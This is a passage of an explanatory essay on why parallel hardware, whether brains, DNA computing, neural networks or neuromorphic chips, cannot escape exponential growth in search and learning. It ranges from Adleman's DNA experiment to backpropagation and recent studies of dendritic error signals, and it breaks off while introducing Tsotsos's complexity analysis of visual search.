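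For smaller problems, the speed of light hardly matters. One processor for each combination of 100 variables would form a ball about 13 kilometres across, which light crosses in under 50 microseconds. But the ball would weigh more than a trillion tonnes if it were as dense as water. Although Vitanyi's argument shows that time must eventually grow exponentially, the hardware becomes impossibly large long before the signal delays become long.

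Distance also affects machines of ordinary size. Vitanyi's example was the Connection Machine, a 1980s computer with 65,536 small processors wired as a hypercube, a network in which 2ⁿ processors each have direct links to *n* others, so any message arrives after at most *n* hops. Keeping the number of hops this low requires long wires, and Vitanyi proved that the average wire in a hypercube must lengthen almost as fast as the cube root of the number of processors. With 2³⁶ processors (about 69 billion, somewhat fewer than the brain has neurons), the average wire would be at least 31 processor widths long, even if wires took up no space.

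### Machines that exist on paper

The idealised machine that Dean and Naibo discuss, which starts new processors at every step, is called the parallel random access machine. Its processors share one memory, and each can reach any part of it in one step, however far away. Theorists have proved that this machine solves in polynomial time exactly the problems that a serial machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. These include every search in which each candidate is easy to test, because a serial machine can test the candidates one after another in the same small memory.

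Complexity theorists call a model of computation reasonable if a simple serial machine (a Turing machine) can imitate it with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant factor more memory. Nobody knows how to imitate the idealised parallel machine without an exponential slowdown, so it does not count as reasonable. Physical constraints remove the exponential gain, but a machine with a million processors can still finish a search nearly a million times sooner. Van Emde Boas's remark, quoted by Dean and Naibo, that with physical constraints "all gains of parallelism seem to be lost" is therefore too strong if he meant every gain.

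*Practical Intractability* (Nayebi, 2012) describes a similar model based on living cells, devised by the mathematician Gheorghe Păun. Membranes enclose objects that change according to rules, and a membrane can divide in two. By dividing repeatedly, the membranes can solve the satisfiability problem (whether some setting of yes/no variables makes a given logical formula true) in linear time, but their number grows exponentially. Nobody had built such a system when Nayebi wrote.

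Nayebi also explains an earlier result by the logician Robin Gandy. Gandy assumed that a machine's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. From principles based on these assumptions, he proved that a parallel machine can't compute anything that a serial machine couldn't eventually compute. Parallelism can therefore change how long a computation takes, but not which problems computation can solve.

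### A search with DNA

In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, carried out a parallel search in a test tube. His problem was about a map of points with one-way connections between some of them. The question is whether any route starts at one given point, ends at another, and passes through every other point exactly once. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Adleman (1994), in *Molecular Computation Of Solutions To Combinatorial Problems*, solved a case with seven points, small enough to solve by looking at it. The method went like this:

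1. He assigned each point a random DNA sequence of 20 letters. For each connection he made a strand that combined the second half of the starting point's sequence with the first half of the end point's.
2. He mixed trillions of copies of these strands with short complementary pieces that held matching strands end to end, and with an enzyme that joined them. The strands assembled themselves into longer ones, each of which spelled out a random route.
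3. He copied only the strands that began and ended at the right points.
4. He sorted the strands by length and kept those that were exactly seven points long.
5. For each point in turn, he used magnetic beads to pull out the strands that contained it, and discarded the rest.
6. Strands remained at the end, so a route existed, and he read it off.

Adleman's laboratory work took about seven days. He estimated that the joining step performed about 10¹⁴ operations, and he thought 10²⁰ would be possible with more DNA.

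Adleman's experiment clearly shows the difference between work and depth. He expected the number of laboratory procedures to grow only in proportion to the number of points, but he wrote that the quantity of DNA "should grow exponentially", because the mixture has to contain enough strands to make it likely that one of them encodes the right route. On a serial computer, the running time would grow exponentially instead.

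Soon afterwards, the complexity theorist Juris Hartmanis calculated in *On the Weight of Computations* (1995) that the DNA needed for 200 points would weigh more than the Earth. The figures below use similar but separate assumptions. Two connections lead on from each point, so there are about 2ⁿ routes, and each route gets a single strand. Each point uses four DNA letters, the fewest that can distinguish 200 points.

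| Points | Strands | Weight of the DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.12 milligrams |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 180 grams |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 280,000 tonnes |
| 154 | 2.3 × 10⁴⁶ | more than the Earth |

DNA is very compact and energy-efficient, and the quantities needed look manageable for searches of up to about 70 points. A 70-point search would take about a cupful of DNA, but a 100-point search would take enough to fill a very large ship. Adleman called his method naive and expected better molecular algorithms to extend its reach, which they did, but not by much. In 2002, he was part of the group that solved a satisfiability problem with 20 variables, reported in *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer* (Braich, Chelyapov and colleagues). A serial processor can try all 2²⁰ settings of those variables, about a million, in roughly a thousandth of a second.

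A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course described DNA computing as a way to get "a lot more raw computing power", which does not make the problem itself any easier. According to Nayebi, the field had largely turned by 2012 to controlling tiny structures and the movements of molecules.

### Networks with 2ⁿ states

Another argument for parallelism is based on the number of states a network can be in, but a network cannot necessarily search as many possibilities as it has states. If each of *n* neurons is either firing or silent, the network has 2ⁿ possible patterns. Even the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* have about 10⁹¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

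But the worm's nervous system, like Feldman's group of 100 units, can form only one pattern at a time. So can 38 bytes of computer memory, which have just as many possible states. If every neuron can change state a thousand times a second, the network passes through at most a thousand patterns a second, or about 3 × 10¹² in a century. The number of possible patterns measures how much a system can store, since *n* yes/no units store *n* bits, but the number it can examine depends on how many operations it performs.

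Even a quantum computer does not get an exponential gain this way, although the physical description of *n* quantum bits involves all 2ⁿ patterns together. Nayebi summarises the known result that when the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it, quantum algorithms offer at most a polynomial speedup over ordinary ones. To do better, an algorithm has to use further information about the problem's structure.

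A better version of the argument is that the network might settle into the right pattern without visiting the others, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without trying every spot on the slope. In *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (1985), the physicist John Hopfield and the neuroscientist David Tank tried this on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

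For *n* cities, Hopfield and Tank simulated a network of *n*² neurons, in a grid with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. If the neuron in row 3 and column 5 is on, the salesman visits city 3 fifth. They defined an energy that rises if a city appears at two positions, if two cities share a position, or if the number of active neurons differs from *n*. Longer tours also have higher energy. They set the connections so that the energy can only fall as the network runs. The network stops when no small change would lower the energy further.

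The number of neurons grows only as *n*², and the network settles quickly, so if it had always settled on the shortest tour, it would have avoided the exponential growth of the search. The first results looked promising. With ten cities, which allow 181,440 tours, 16 of 20 runs from random starting states ended in valid tours, and about half of the 20 found one of the two shortest. With 30 cities, the network found fairly good tours but not the best ones.

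Gregory Wilson and Stuart Pawley of the University of Edinburgh reported in *On the Stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem Algorithm of Hopfield and Tank* (1988) that they could not reproduce this success. Of 100 runs on ten-city problems, only 15 ended in valid tours, and those were little better than tours chosen at random. In 45 runs the network froze in a state that was not a tour, and in the other 40 it had not settled when Wilson and Pawley stopped the simulation. An ordinary program could have checked all 181,440 possible tours in well under a second.

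Later researchers changed the energy so that networks settled reliably on valid tours, but the main fault remained. A network can stop in any low spot in the energy, and nothing guarantees that it is the lowest. The number of low spots can grow exponentially with the number of cities.

Jehoshua Bruck and Joseph Goodman proved a theorem about this difficulty in *On the Power of Neural Networks for Solving Hard Problems* (1990). They considered networks of this general kind whose size grows only polynomially with the problem. If such a network always settled on a correct answer to a problem like the travelling salesman's, then every unsolvable case of such problems would have a short proof that it is unsolvable. Complexity theorists widely believe this is false. Unless that belief is wrong, a network that always gets the right answer needs more than polynomially many neurons, however long it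 takes to settle.

Heuristic networks can still be useful, since a traveling salesman may need only a good tour, not the shortest one. But the reduction in computation then comes from accepting an imperfect answer, and a serial computer that simulates the network benefits from this too.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips copy more of the brain's design than ordinary AI chips do. They consist of many small artificial neurons that store their weights close by and communicate by spikes. James Aimone, who studies these chips at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "brain-scale neuromorphic systems" now exist. If the brain's layout could overcome exponential growth, these machines should be able to do so too.

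The reported gains are of other kinds, such as lower energy use. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how the energy use of different designs grows with network size *N*. Placing small memories beside the artificial neurons reduces the growth to the order of *N*². Stacking the memory in three dimensions could reduce it to nearly *N* to the power 3/2, provided that few neurons are active at once, since a dense stack is hard to cool. A network a hundred times as large would then use about 1,000 times as much energy, instead of 10,000 times.

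This saving is valuable and grows with network size, but only polynomially in *N*. If a search gave every combination its own neuron, each added yes/no variable would double *N* and still nearly triple the energy. A chip with as many neurons as the brain could cover all combinations of only 36 such variables at once.

In *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), Aimone argues that the time a neuromorphic system takes grows in the same way as that of a conventional computer with unlimited processors, so it is determined by the computation's depth. This requires enough neurons, and the number needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. He argues that the chips differ from conventional machines in their energy use. A conventional machine's energy use depends on the total work, while a neuromorphic system's depends on how much its state changes from step to step, so it is most efficient on problems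 in which little changes at any moment.

*The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) summarises a talk in which Aimone named sampling as a task where neuromorphic systems excel. Sampling methods estimate a quantity by averaging many random trials. The trials don't depend on one another, so the depth is small and parallel hardware helps a great deal. But the number of trials needed does not change, and the square-root rule for averaging neurons also applies to trials.

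Engineers also apply neuromorphic hardware directly to hard search problems. *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025) promises "low power, low latency and small footprint" in its subtitle. Metaheuristics are general methods for finding good solutions without examining every possibility, usually with no guarantee of finding the best one. These hardware improvements would reduce the time, energy and space needed to run such a method, but they would not change how the difficulty grows with problem size.

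### Problems small enough for a finite brain

Theorems about exponential growth describe what happens as *n* increases without limit, but they are also relevant to a brain, which is finite and meets only problems of limited size. In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Tarek Besold and Robert Robere (2013) discuss the objection that the theorems don't apply to finite systems. They concede that, in principle, any real computer has a fixed amount of memory and is less powerful than the machines the theorems describe. But the theorems are about rates of growth, and a rate of growth puts an upper limit, which depends on the problem, on the size of the problems that a finite system can solve comfortably.

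Some people similarly argue that Vitanyi's speed-of-light limit matters only for large *n* and can safely be ignored. He calls this "a curious defence" in a field whose results all hold only for large *n*.

Brent's theorem gives the limit for an exhaustive search by a machine like the brain. The table assumes 10¹² operations at once, in steps of one millisecond, with one operation per test and *n* extra steps for gathering the results.

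| Yes/no variables | Serial processor, 10⁹ operations per second | 10¹² operations per millisecond step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 millisecond | about 20 milliseconds |
| 30 | 1 second | about 30 milliseconds |
| 40 | 18 minutes | about 40 milliseconds |
| 50 | 13 days | about 1 second |
| 60 | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

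With 20 variables the serial processor is faster, because the parallel machine's many processors don't make up for its slow steps. From about 25 to about 50 variables, the parallel machine answers within a second or so, while the serial one takes up to 13 days. In this range the reply succeeds, and so does part of the case for parallelism. A person who faced only such problems could solve them by brute force, at least if the whole brain could work on nothing else. The parallel machine's running time would show no visible exponential growth until around 45 variables, because below that the depth of the computation takes up most of the time.

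At 60 variables the search takes too long for a conversation, and at 80 it takes about 40 years. The range of problem sizes where parallel hardware helps shifts if the cost grows more slowly or the method improves. For a cost of 2 to the power *n*/1000, the range is about 25,000 to 50,000 variables. As an example of a better method, checking every order of thirty deliveries would take four billion years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a relative of Bellman's method needs only about 10¹² operations. The cost of that method also grows exponentially, and sixty deliveries would take about seven weeks at the same speed.

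Everyday problems often have too many possibilities for parallel hardware to search exhaustively, if the possibilities are counted naively. If each of the million nerve fibres from one eye were either on or off, there would be 2 to the power of a million possible images. Even a patch of a hundred fibres has more combinations than the brain could examine in a lifetime, so the brain can't recognise scenes by checking every possible image.

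The question matters in practice for cognitive science, where researchers write precise models of what the mind computes. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) lists fifteen such models that researchers have described as intractable in their general form. They cover planning, analogy, decision-making, vision and other abilities, and one describes how neural networks settle. The paper also lists parallelism among the objections that cognitive scientists raise to such findings.

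For any one of these models, that objection works only if the problems people solve fall within the narrow range where the parallel machine is fast enough and a serial one isn't. Besold and Robere propose a more promising condition, in which the number of operations grows exponentially only with some quantity that stays small in practice. A method that takes 2ᵏ × *n*² operations needs about 10¹² when *k* = 20 and *n* = 1,000, which either kind of machine can manage.

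Van Rooij suggests checking such a condition by first verifying that the critical quantity is small in real life, then making it large in the laboratory to see whether people's performance breaks down. The same test could apply to brute-force search. If people solved a problem by testing every combination in parallel, they would answer almost equally fast up to about 45 variables, and each variable beyond that would nearly double the time.

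## Learning in many dimensions, and what parallel synaptic updates add

A brain that can't examine every possibility might instead learn which answers tend to be right, but learning also requires resources that grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Parallel hardware affects each of the three forms of Bellman's curse differently.

| Form of the curse | What grows exponentially with the number of variables | What parallel hardware does |
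|---|---|---|
| Search | Possibilities to examine | Divides the time by a fixed number |
| Approximation | Stored values needed to represent a function | Adds storage, if each unit has its own memory |
| Sample | Observations needed to learn the function | Nothing, unless the extra units gather new observations |

For search, a million times more hardware adds only about 20 yes/no variables. The other two forms need separate arithmetic.

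### How many observations a learner needs

Suppose someone wants to predict house prices from *d* variables, such as floor area and age, after seeing *n* houses and their prices. The number of houses needed depends on how smoothly prices vary. Smoothness *s* = 1 means the price can't change faster than some fixed rate as the variables change. Smoothness *s* = 2 means the slope can't change faster than some fixed rate either.

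In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out the best accuracy that any method can guarantee for all functions of a given smoothness. As *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) recounts, the average squared error shrinks no faster than

*n* to the power −2*s*/(2*s* + *d*)

To halve the squared error, the learner therefore has to multiply the number of observations by 2 to the power (2*s* + *d*)/2*s*.

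| Variables *d* | Data needed to halve the squared error, *s* = 1 | The same, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times as much | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 67 million times |

The speed of the computer does not appear in the formula. A machine with a billion processors could analyse each batch of houses almost instantly, but it would still need 64 times as many houses at *d* = 10 and 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many at *d* = 100.

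*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the reason with an artificial function. Halving the range of each variable divides the space of possible inputs into 2ᵈ regions, which is 1,024 for 10 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. Each region has a small bump in the middle that points up or down at random. The function is still smooth in the sense of *s* = 1, but an observation in one region gives no information about the bump in any other. The learner can therefore only guess the direction of a bump in a region without observations, and more computing can't improve the guess.

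Extra smoothness helps, but it doesn't always remove the exponential growth in the number of samples needed. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) describes a result by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski about a class of infinitely smooth functions of *d* variables. For this class, the worst-case error doesn't begin to fall until the learner has at least 2 to the power *d*/2 samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 variables.

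Neural networks are subject to Stone's limit as well. According to *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025), suitably trained deep networks with very many parameters reach his rate, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Faster hardware provides neither of the two basic ways to deal with the curse that *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) names, which are to consider a narrower class of functions or to allow a wider class of algorithms, such as randomised ones.

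Stone's rate is a minimum, however, and a slow learner may not reach it. If an animal has too little time to make full use of what it has seen, a faster brain could bring it closer to the minimum, for example by replaying the day's events during sleep. Real house prices also follow regularities that make them far easier to learn than the worst case, but those regularities are part of the problem, so a serial learner can use them too.

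Parallel senses don't avoid the difficulty either. An eye with a million nerve fibres takes in a million variables at once, which increases *d* but not *n*. The fibres provide extra observations only if the same rule applies at many places in the image, which is another regularity of the problem.

### Synapses as storage

The strongest case for parallelism concerns storage. A neural network represents a function by its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In the brain, these are mainly the strengths of synapses. Because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it, a brain with more synapses does more work per second and also holds more parameters. Extra speed can't make up for a lack of parameters, since a network with too few will never represent a complicated function, however long it runs.

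Parallelism also makes a large memory usable. A serial computer could store 10¹⁵ weights on disks, but a processor performing a billion operations a second would take about 12 days to use each weight once. If the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, it could use that many weights every second. Bellman and Dreyfus wanted to trade computing time for memory, whereas in the brain the same tissue provides both.

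How far does the storage go? According to *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions* (2017), a method that uses *n* terms to represent a function with smoothness *s* in *d* variables can in general reach an accuracy of at most *n* to the power −*s*/*d*. To get the error down to *ε*, it therefore needs on the order of

(1/*ε*) to the power *d*/*s*

stored values. With *s* = 1 and an error of a tenth, that means storing a value for about every tenth of each variable's range, or 10ᵈ values in all. The table ignores constant factors.

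| Stored values | Variables covered, *s* = 1 | Variables covered, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 9 | 18 |
| 10¹⁵ (the brain, upper estimate) | 15 | 30 |
| 10²¹ (a million times more) | 21 | 42 |

A brain-sized store can handle six more variables than a billion weights can, or twelve more if the function is smoother. Speed alone could not provide this gain, but each further variable still multiplies the number of weights required by ten, or by about three for the smoother function. For a function of 100 variables with *s* = 1, doubling the number of synapses would reduce the error by only 0.7 percent.

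A deep network can lower the exponent. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) cites a theorem by Dmitry Yarotsky on networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. To approximate an arbitrary function with *s* = 1, such a network needs a size of at least about (1/*ε*) to the power *d*/2. For 100 variables and an error of a tenth, this is 10⁵⁰ instead of 10¹⁰⁰, still far more than the number of synapses in the brain.

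A simple count gives a similar limit for yes/no questions. There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ different rules that assign an answer to every combination of *N* yes/no inputs, so a system that can store any of these rules needs at least 2ᴺ bits. With 10¹⁵ synapses at 5 bits each, the brain could store an arbitrary rule on up to 52 inputs. Which neuron each synapse connects to could encode up to 36 more bits per synapse, which would raise the limit to 55. A million times as many synapses would add 20 inputs.

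These limits apply to arbitrary functions. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) emphasises that no approximation method avoids the curse if all that is known about a function is that it is smooth. Additional structure can make the curse avoidable, and *Position* (2025) argues that deep networks succeed because many useful functions consist of simpler functions of a few variables each.

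Having enough units doesn't guarantee that a network can learn to use them. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025) cites a proof that training a network with a single hidden layer (units between input and output) suffers from the curse for some functions with *s* = 1. The proof makes no assumption about the network's width, so adding more units side by side, which is the brain's kind of parallelism, would not help with those functions.

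### One event, many changes

Proponents also point out that the brain's synapses update at the same time. The literal claim is plausible. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports on a mechanism by which one event can change neural connections. But even if an event could change all 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would not have learned 10¹⁴ things from it, because every change would draw on the same observation.

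A single artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs shows the difference. It predicts a quantity *y* by multiplying each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding up the results. After each observation, a standard rule corrects the weights:

change in *w*ᵢ = *η* × (*y* − prediction) × *x*ᵢ

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Each weight's update depends only on its own input and the shared prediction error, so all 1,000 weights can change at once. But one observation gives only one equation in 1,000 unknowns, so many settings of the weights fit it equally well. If there is no noise and the learner has no prior knowledge, it needs 1,000 different observations to determine the weights. Parallel updates make each correction up to 1,000 times faster, but they don't reduce the number of observations needed.

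### Testing weights and computing gradients

In a network with several layers, it is hard to tell which weights caused an error. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* notes that nobody knows how the brain solves it.

The simplest solution is to test one weight at a time:

1. Run the network on an example and record the error.
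2. Change one weight slightly, run the network again, and record how much the error changes.
3. Restore the weight and do the same with the next one.

The gradient lists how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight increases. Estimating it by testing one weight at a time takes about *m* runs for a network with *m* weights. Each run uses every weight once, so the whole test takes about *m*² operations.

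Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes the same gradient in one run forward and one backward. If unit *i* receives a total input *z*ᵢ and outputs *f*(*z*ᵢ), let *δ*ᵢ be the rate at which the network's error changes as *z*ᵢ changes. The method computes *δ* for the output units first and then works backward through the layers:

*δ*ᵢ = *f*′(*z*ᵢ) × the sum, over the units *k* that *i* feeds, of *w*ₖᵢ × *δ*ₖ

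gradient for the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* = *δ*ᵢ × the output of *j*

Here *f*′ is the slope of *f*, and *w*ₖᵢ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *k*. The backward run uses each weight about once, so the total is about 2*m* operations. Like Bellman's method, backpropagation stores intermediate results and reuses them.

Testing 10¹⁴ weights one at a time would take 10²⁸ operations for each example. A machine with the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 320,000 years, while backpropagation would take a fifth of a second on the same machine. Backpropagation cuts the number of operations by a factor of about half the number of weights. This saving comes entirely from the algorithm, so a serial computer would save the same factor. Matching backpropagation's speed with hardware alone would take about 10¹⁴ copies of the network, each testing a different weight.

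A cheaper alternative is to change all the weights at once. In weight perturbation, every weight receives a small random nudge *ξ*ᵢ, and the network learns one number, the resulting change in its error:

change in *w*ᵢ = −*η* × (error with nudges − error without) × *ξ*ᵢ/*σ*²

Here *σ* is the typical size of a nudge. If the error falls, each weight moves in the direction of its nudge, and otherwise it moves the other way. No signal has to travel backward through the layers, so this method fits very well with the idea that all synapses update at once.

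However, nudging very many weights in a random direction brings very little improvement. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) calculates that combining *k* random nudges gives about √(*k*/*m*) of the improvement from a gradient step of the same length, where *m* is the number of weights. One nudge to 10¹⁴ weights gives about a ten-millionth of that improvement. Getting near the full improvement takes roughly as many nudges as there are weights, so updating them all at once saves almost nothing over testing them separately.

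For an animal, a poor algorithm also wastes observations. A computer can rerun the same example with slightly different weights, but an animal can't relive an event, so each synaptic change it tests may require a new attempt at the task. A better algorithm can reduce the number of observations an animal uses, although not below the minimum that Stone's rate sets for arbitrary functions.

A variant called node perturbation nudges the input of each neuron instead of each weight. If neurons are nudged one at a time, this takes one run per neuron, so the human brain would need 86 billion runs instead of 10¹⁴. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) describes node perturbation as a way to train large networks in hardware. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) cites earlier research by Werfel and colleagues, which found that backpropagation learns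 fastest, followed by node perturbation and then weight perturbation.

Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, compared backpropagation with weight perturbation by training networks to recognise handwritten digits from a standard set of 60,000 images. The smaller network had one hidden layer and about 80,000 weights. After ten passes through the images, it classified 97.4 percent of the test images correctly when trained with backpropagation and 90.2 percent when trained with weight perturbation. In a network with five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1 percent.

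With much longer training, weight perturbation brought the smaller network to about 97 percent. At 4,000 images per update, this took up to 30,000 passes through the data, or 3,000 times as many as backpropagation used. This ratio is well below the number of weights, perhaps because recognising digits doesn't require 80,000 independent adjustments. The experiments come from a 2023 master's thesis on one easy task, and Inoue judged the final gap by eye from plotted curves, so the ratio is rough.

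Some local learning rules change a synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, so they parallelise perfectly. *A Theory of Local Learning* found that such rules, with feedback only at the output layer, could teach a small two-layer network all 256 yes/no functions of three inputs. The same approach failed on handwritten digits. To reach a minimum of the error, the deeper weights need information about the right answer, which purely local rules cannot deliver.

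### Whether brains compute gradients

Backpropagation is so much more efficient than the alternatives that *A Theory of Local Learning* raises the question of whether evolution must have discovered some form of it. But since Francis Crick wrote a sceptical article in 1989, many scientists have believed that the brain can't do it.

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual reasons to doubt that the cortex learns by backpropagation. In backpropagation, the change in a synapse depends on all the neurons downstream, whereas synapses in the cortex seem to respond only to the two neurons they join, perhaps together with a chemical signal released over a wide area. Backpropagation also alternates between forward and backward phases, while the cortex runs continuously. It also needs an exact copy of the forward weights in the backward pathway, though this may be the least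 serious problem, since simulated networks can learn nearly as well with random backward weights.

Recent models show that brain-like circuits could get around these obstacles. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, designed a model of several cortical areas in which separate groups of neurons represent features and errors. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) argues that the brain could carry out backpropagation in several ways. It describes gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights along the gradient, as perhaps a "uniquely efficient" way to search huge parameter spaces. On this view, the efficiency comes from the learning algorithm. The argument shows only that brains could use gradients, and the evidence that they do is weaker.

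The most direct evidence comes from a mouse study, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), in which eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern toward an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other group turned it away. The researchers therefore knew which way each neuron's activity should change, which is normally impossible.

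The researchers compared signals in the neurons' dendrites with signals near the cell bodies. When the error was falling, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second. When the error was rising, the pattern reversed. A single signal sent to all neurons would have affected both groups the same way. The opposite patterns appeared in all six mice. When the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit the dendrites, the patterns disappeared and learning suffered.

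The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, contrasts the finding with learning from chemicals such as dopamine, in which "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". A separate signal for each neuron is much closer to what backpropagation requires, which is one *δ* per neuron that each synapse can multiply by its own input.

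The experiment still does not show that brains compute gradients. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas the signals in classical backpropagation follow the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only guide activity from moment to moment. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, but backpropagation is most useful for neurons that affect the outcome through many layers of other neurons.

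Recordings from the visual system give mixed evidence on whether the brain learns by backpropagation. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in artificial vision networks with people's brain responses to photographs. The gradients predicted activity in higher visual areas, especially the later responses, but their order and layout didn't match the brain's hierarchy. They conclude that the brain and the networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms. Older recordings from monkey visual cortex, described in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, fit a model in which neurons encode errors as well as features, but many algorithms other than backpropagation also use errors.

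The brain therefore probably has something better than a single broadcast signal, at least for some neurons, but nobody has shown that it computes gradients through many layers. If it does, the resulting efficiency comes from the algorithm, which a serial machine could also use.

### One lifetime of data

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds. If experience had to set each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, even at one bit per synapse, a person would need to learn an average of 40,000 bits of useful information every second, awake or asleep.

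The senses may deliver that much. If each of the million nerve fibres from each eye carried one bit a second, the two eyes would supply 50 times as much over a lifetime. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and few come with a correction from a teacher. A person who heard the name of one of 1,000 objects every second for life would receive about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or one bit for every 4,000 synapses. If people learn most of their synaptic strengths, they must learn them mainly without a teacher, for example by predicting what they will see next.

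Learning without a teacher doesn't escape the curse of dimensionality, even when the task is only to estimate how common each combination of sensory values is. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the number of observations needed in the worst case as about (1/*ε*) to the power 1 + *d*/2*s*, where *ε* is the squared error. With *s* = 1 and a squared error of 0.1, this is a million observations for 10 variables and 10⁵¹ for 100.

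Artificial networks often learn well with more parameters than observations, so the shortage of data does not show that the brain has too many synapses. Spare synapses may make learning easier, but they can't make up for missing data.

### Gathering experience in parallel

Gathering more observations in the same time requires more observers. Three kinds of groups collect experience in parallel, and they differ mainly in how much of it their members can pass on.

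Evolution tests many organisms at once. In the simplest model, a population tries *k* random variants and keeps the best one. *A Theory of Local Learning* analyses this method as a way to train networks. Choosing the best variant conveys log₂ *k* bits, and the expected improvement grows as the square root of log *k*. A population of a million gets 20 bits from each generation, compared with 10 for a population of a thousand, but improves only about 1.4 times as much. Real evolution can do better because sexual reproduction combines useful variants from different parents.

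Each step of evolution still takes a generation, which for humans means decades. Evolution can also pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it stores at most 6 billion bits, or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse. Evolution can supply a brain's general plan, its learning rules and some instincts, but it can't specify most synaptic strengths individually.

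Through culture, people pass on what they learn during their lives. Nobody has to discover for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous, and writing preserves observations from people who died long ago. But this transfer is slow. Speech conveys some tens of bits a second, so even a lifetime of nonstop listening would supply only about 10¹¹ bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. A teacher can't copy synaptic strengths into a pupil, because their brains are wired differently. The pupil has to rebuild the knowledge from words and examples.

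Machines don't have this problem. A company can run the same network on a thousand computers, give each one different data, average the gradients they compute, and apply the result to every copy. Each copy then learns from all the data, and the copies can exchange a number for every weight. A fleet of a thousand robots or cars could pool its experience this way and gather in a day what one machine would need nearly three years to collect.

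Running copies in parallel, however, doesn't reduce the total number of observations needed. The copies have to train on different data, since a thousand copies trained on the same data learn only what one would. They also spend time and energy exchanging updates, and past some number of copies, averaging more gradients at each step hardly speeds up training.

The table uses Stone's formula to estimate roughly how much squared error would remain after observers pool their data, as a share of the error after a single observation. It again ignores constant factors, and it assumes that *s* = 1 and that each observer makes one independent observation per second for 80 years, all shared perfectly.

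| Observers | Observations | Error left, 10 variables | Error left, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.7% | 65% |
| A thousand machines sharing weights | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.9% | 57% |
| All eight billion people alive | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% | 42% |

With 10 variables, pooling observations from a thousand machines cuts the remaining error to about a third of one person's. With 100 variables, the same pooling cuts it by only 13 percent, and all of humanity, observing without a break for 80 years, would still have 42 percent of the original error.

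## How brains and programs avoid exponential search

Parallel hardware lets an exhaustive search handle only a few more variables, and pooling the experience of everyone alive would barely improve a guess about an arbitrary function of 100 variables. Yet people recognise a friend in a crowd at a glance. Vision is a good place to look for an explanation because researchers can count the possibilities and work out which ones a visual system never has to examine.

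### Finding a pattern in an image

Since the 1980s, John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, has asked whether a brain has the resources to work the way proposed accounts of vision describe. He analysed the basic task of deciding whether some part of a test image matches a goal image. In the hardest version, the searcher cannot use knowledge of the target to guide the search, so the matching part could be any collection of image elements, however scattered. An example is picking out a hexagon in a sky full of stars.

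His review *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017) starts from the cost of trying everything. If the image has *P* elements, such as pixels, and each can carry *M* features, such as colour and texture, the cost is on the order of

*P*² × 2ᴾ × 2ᴹ

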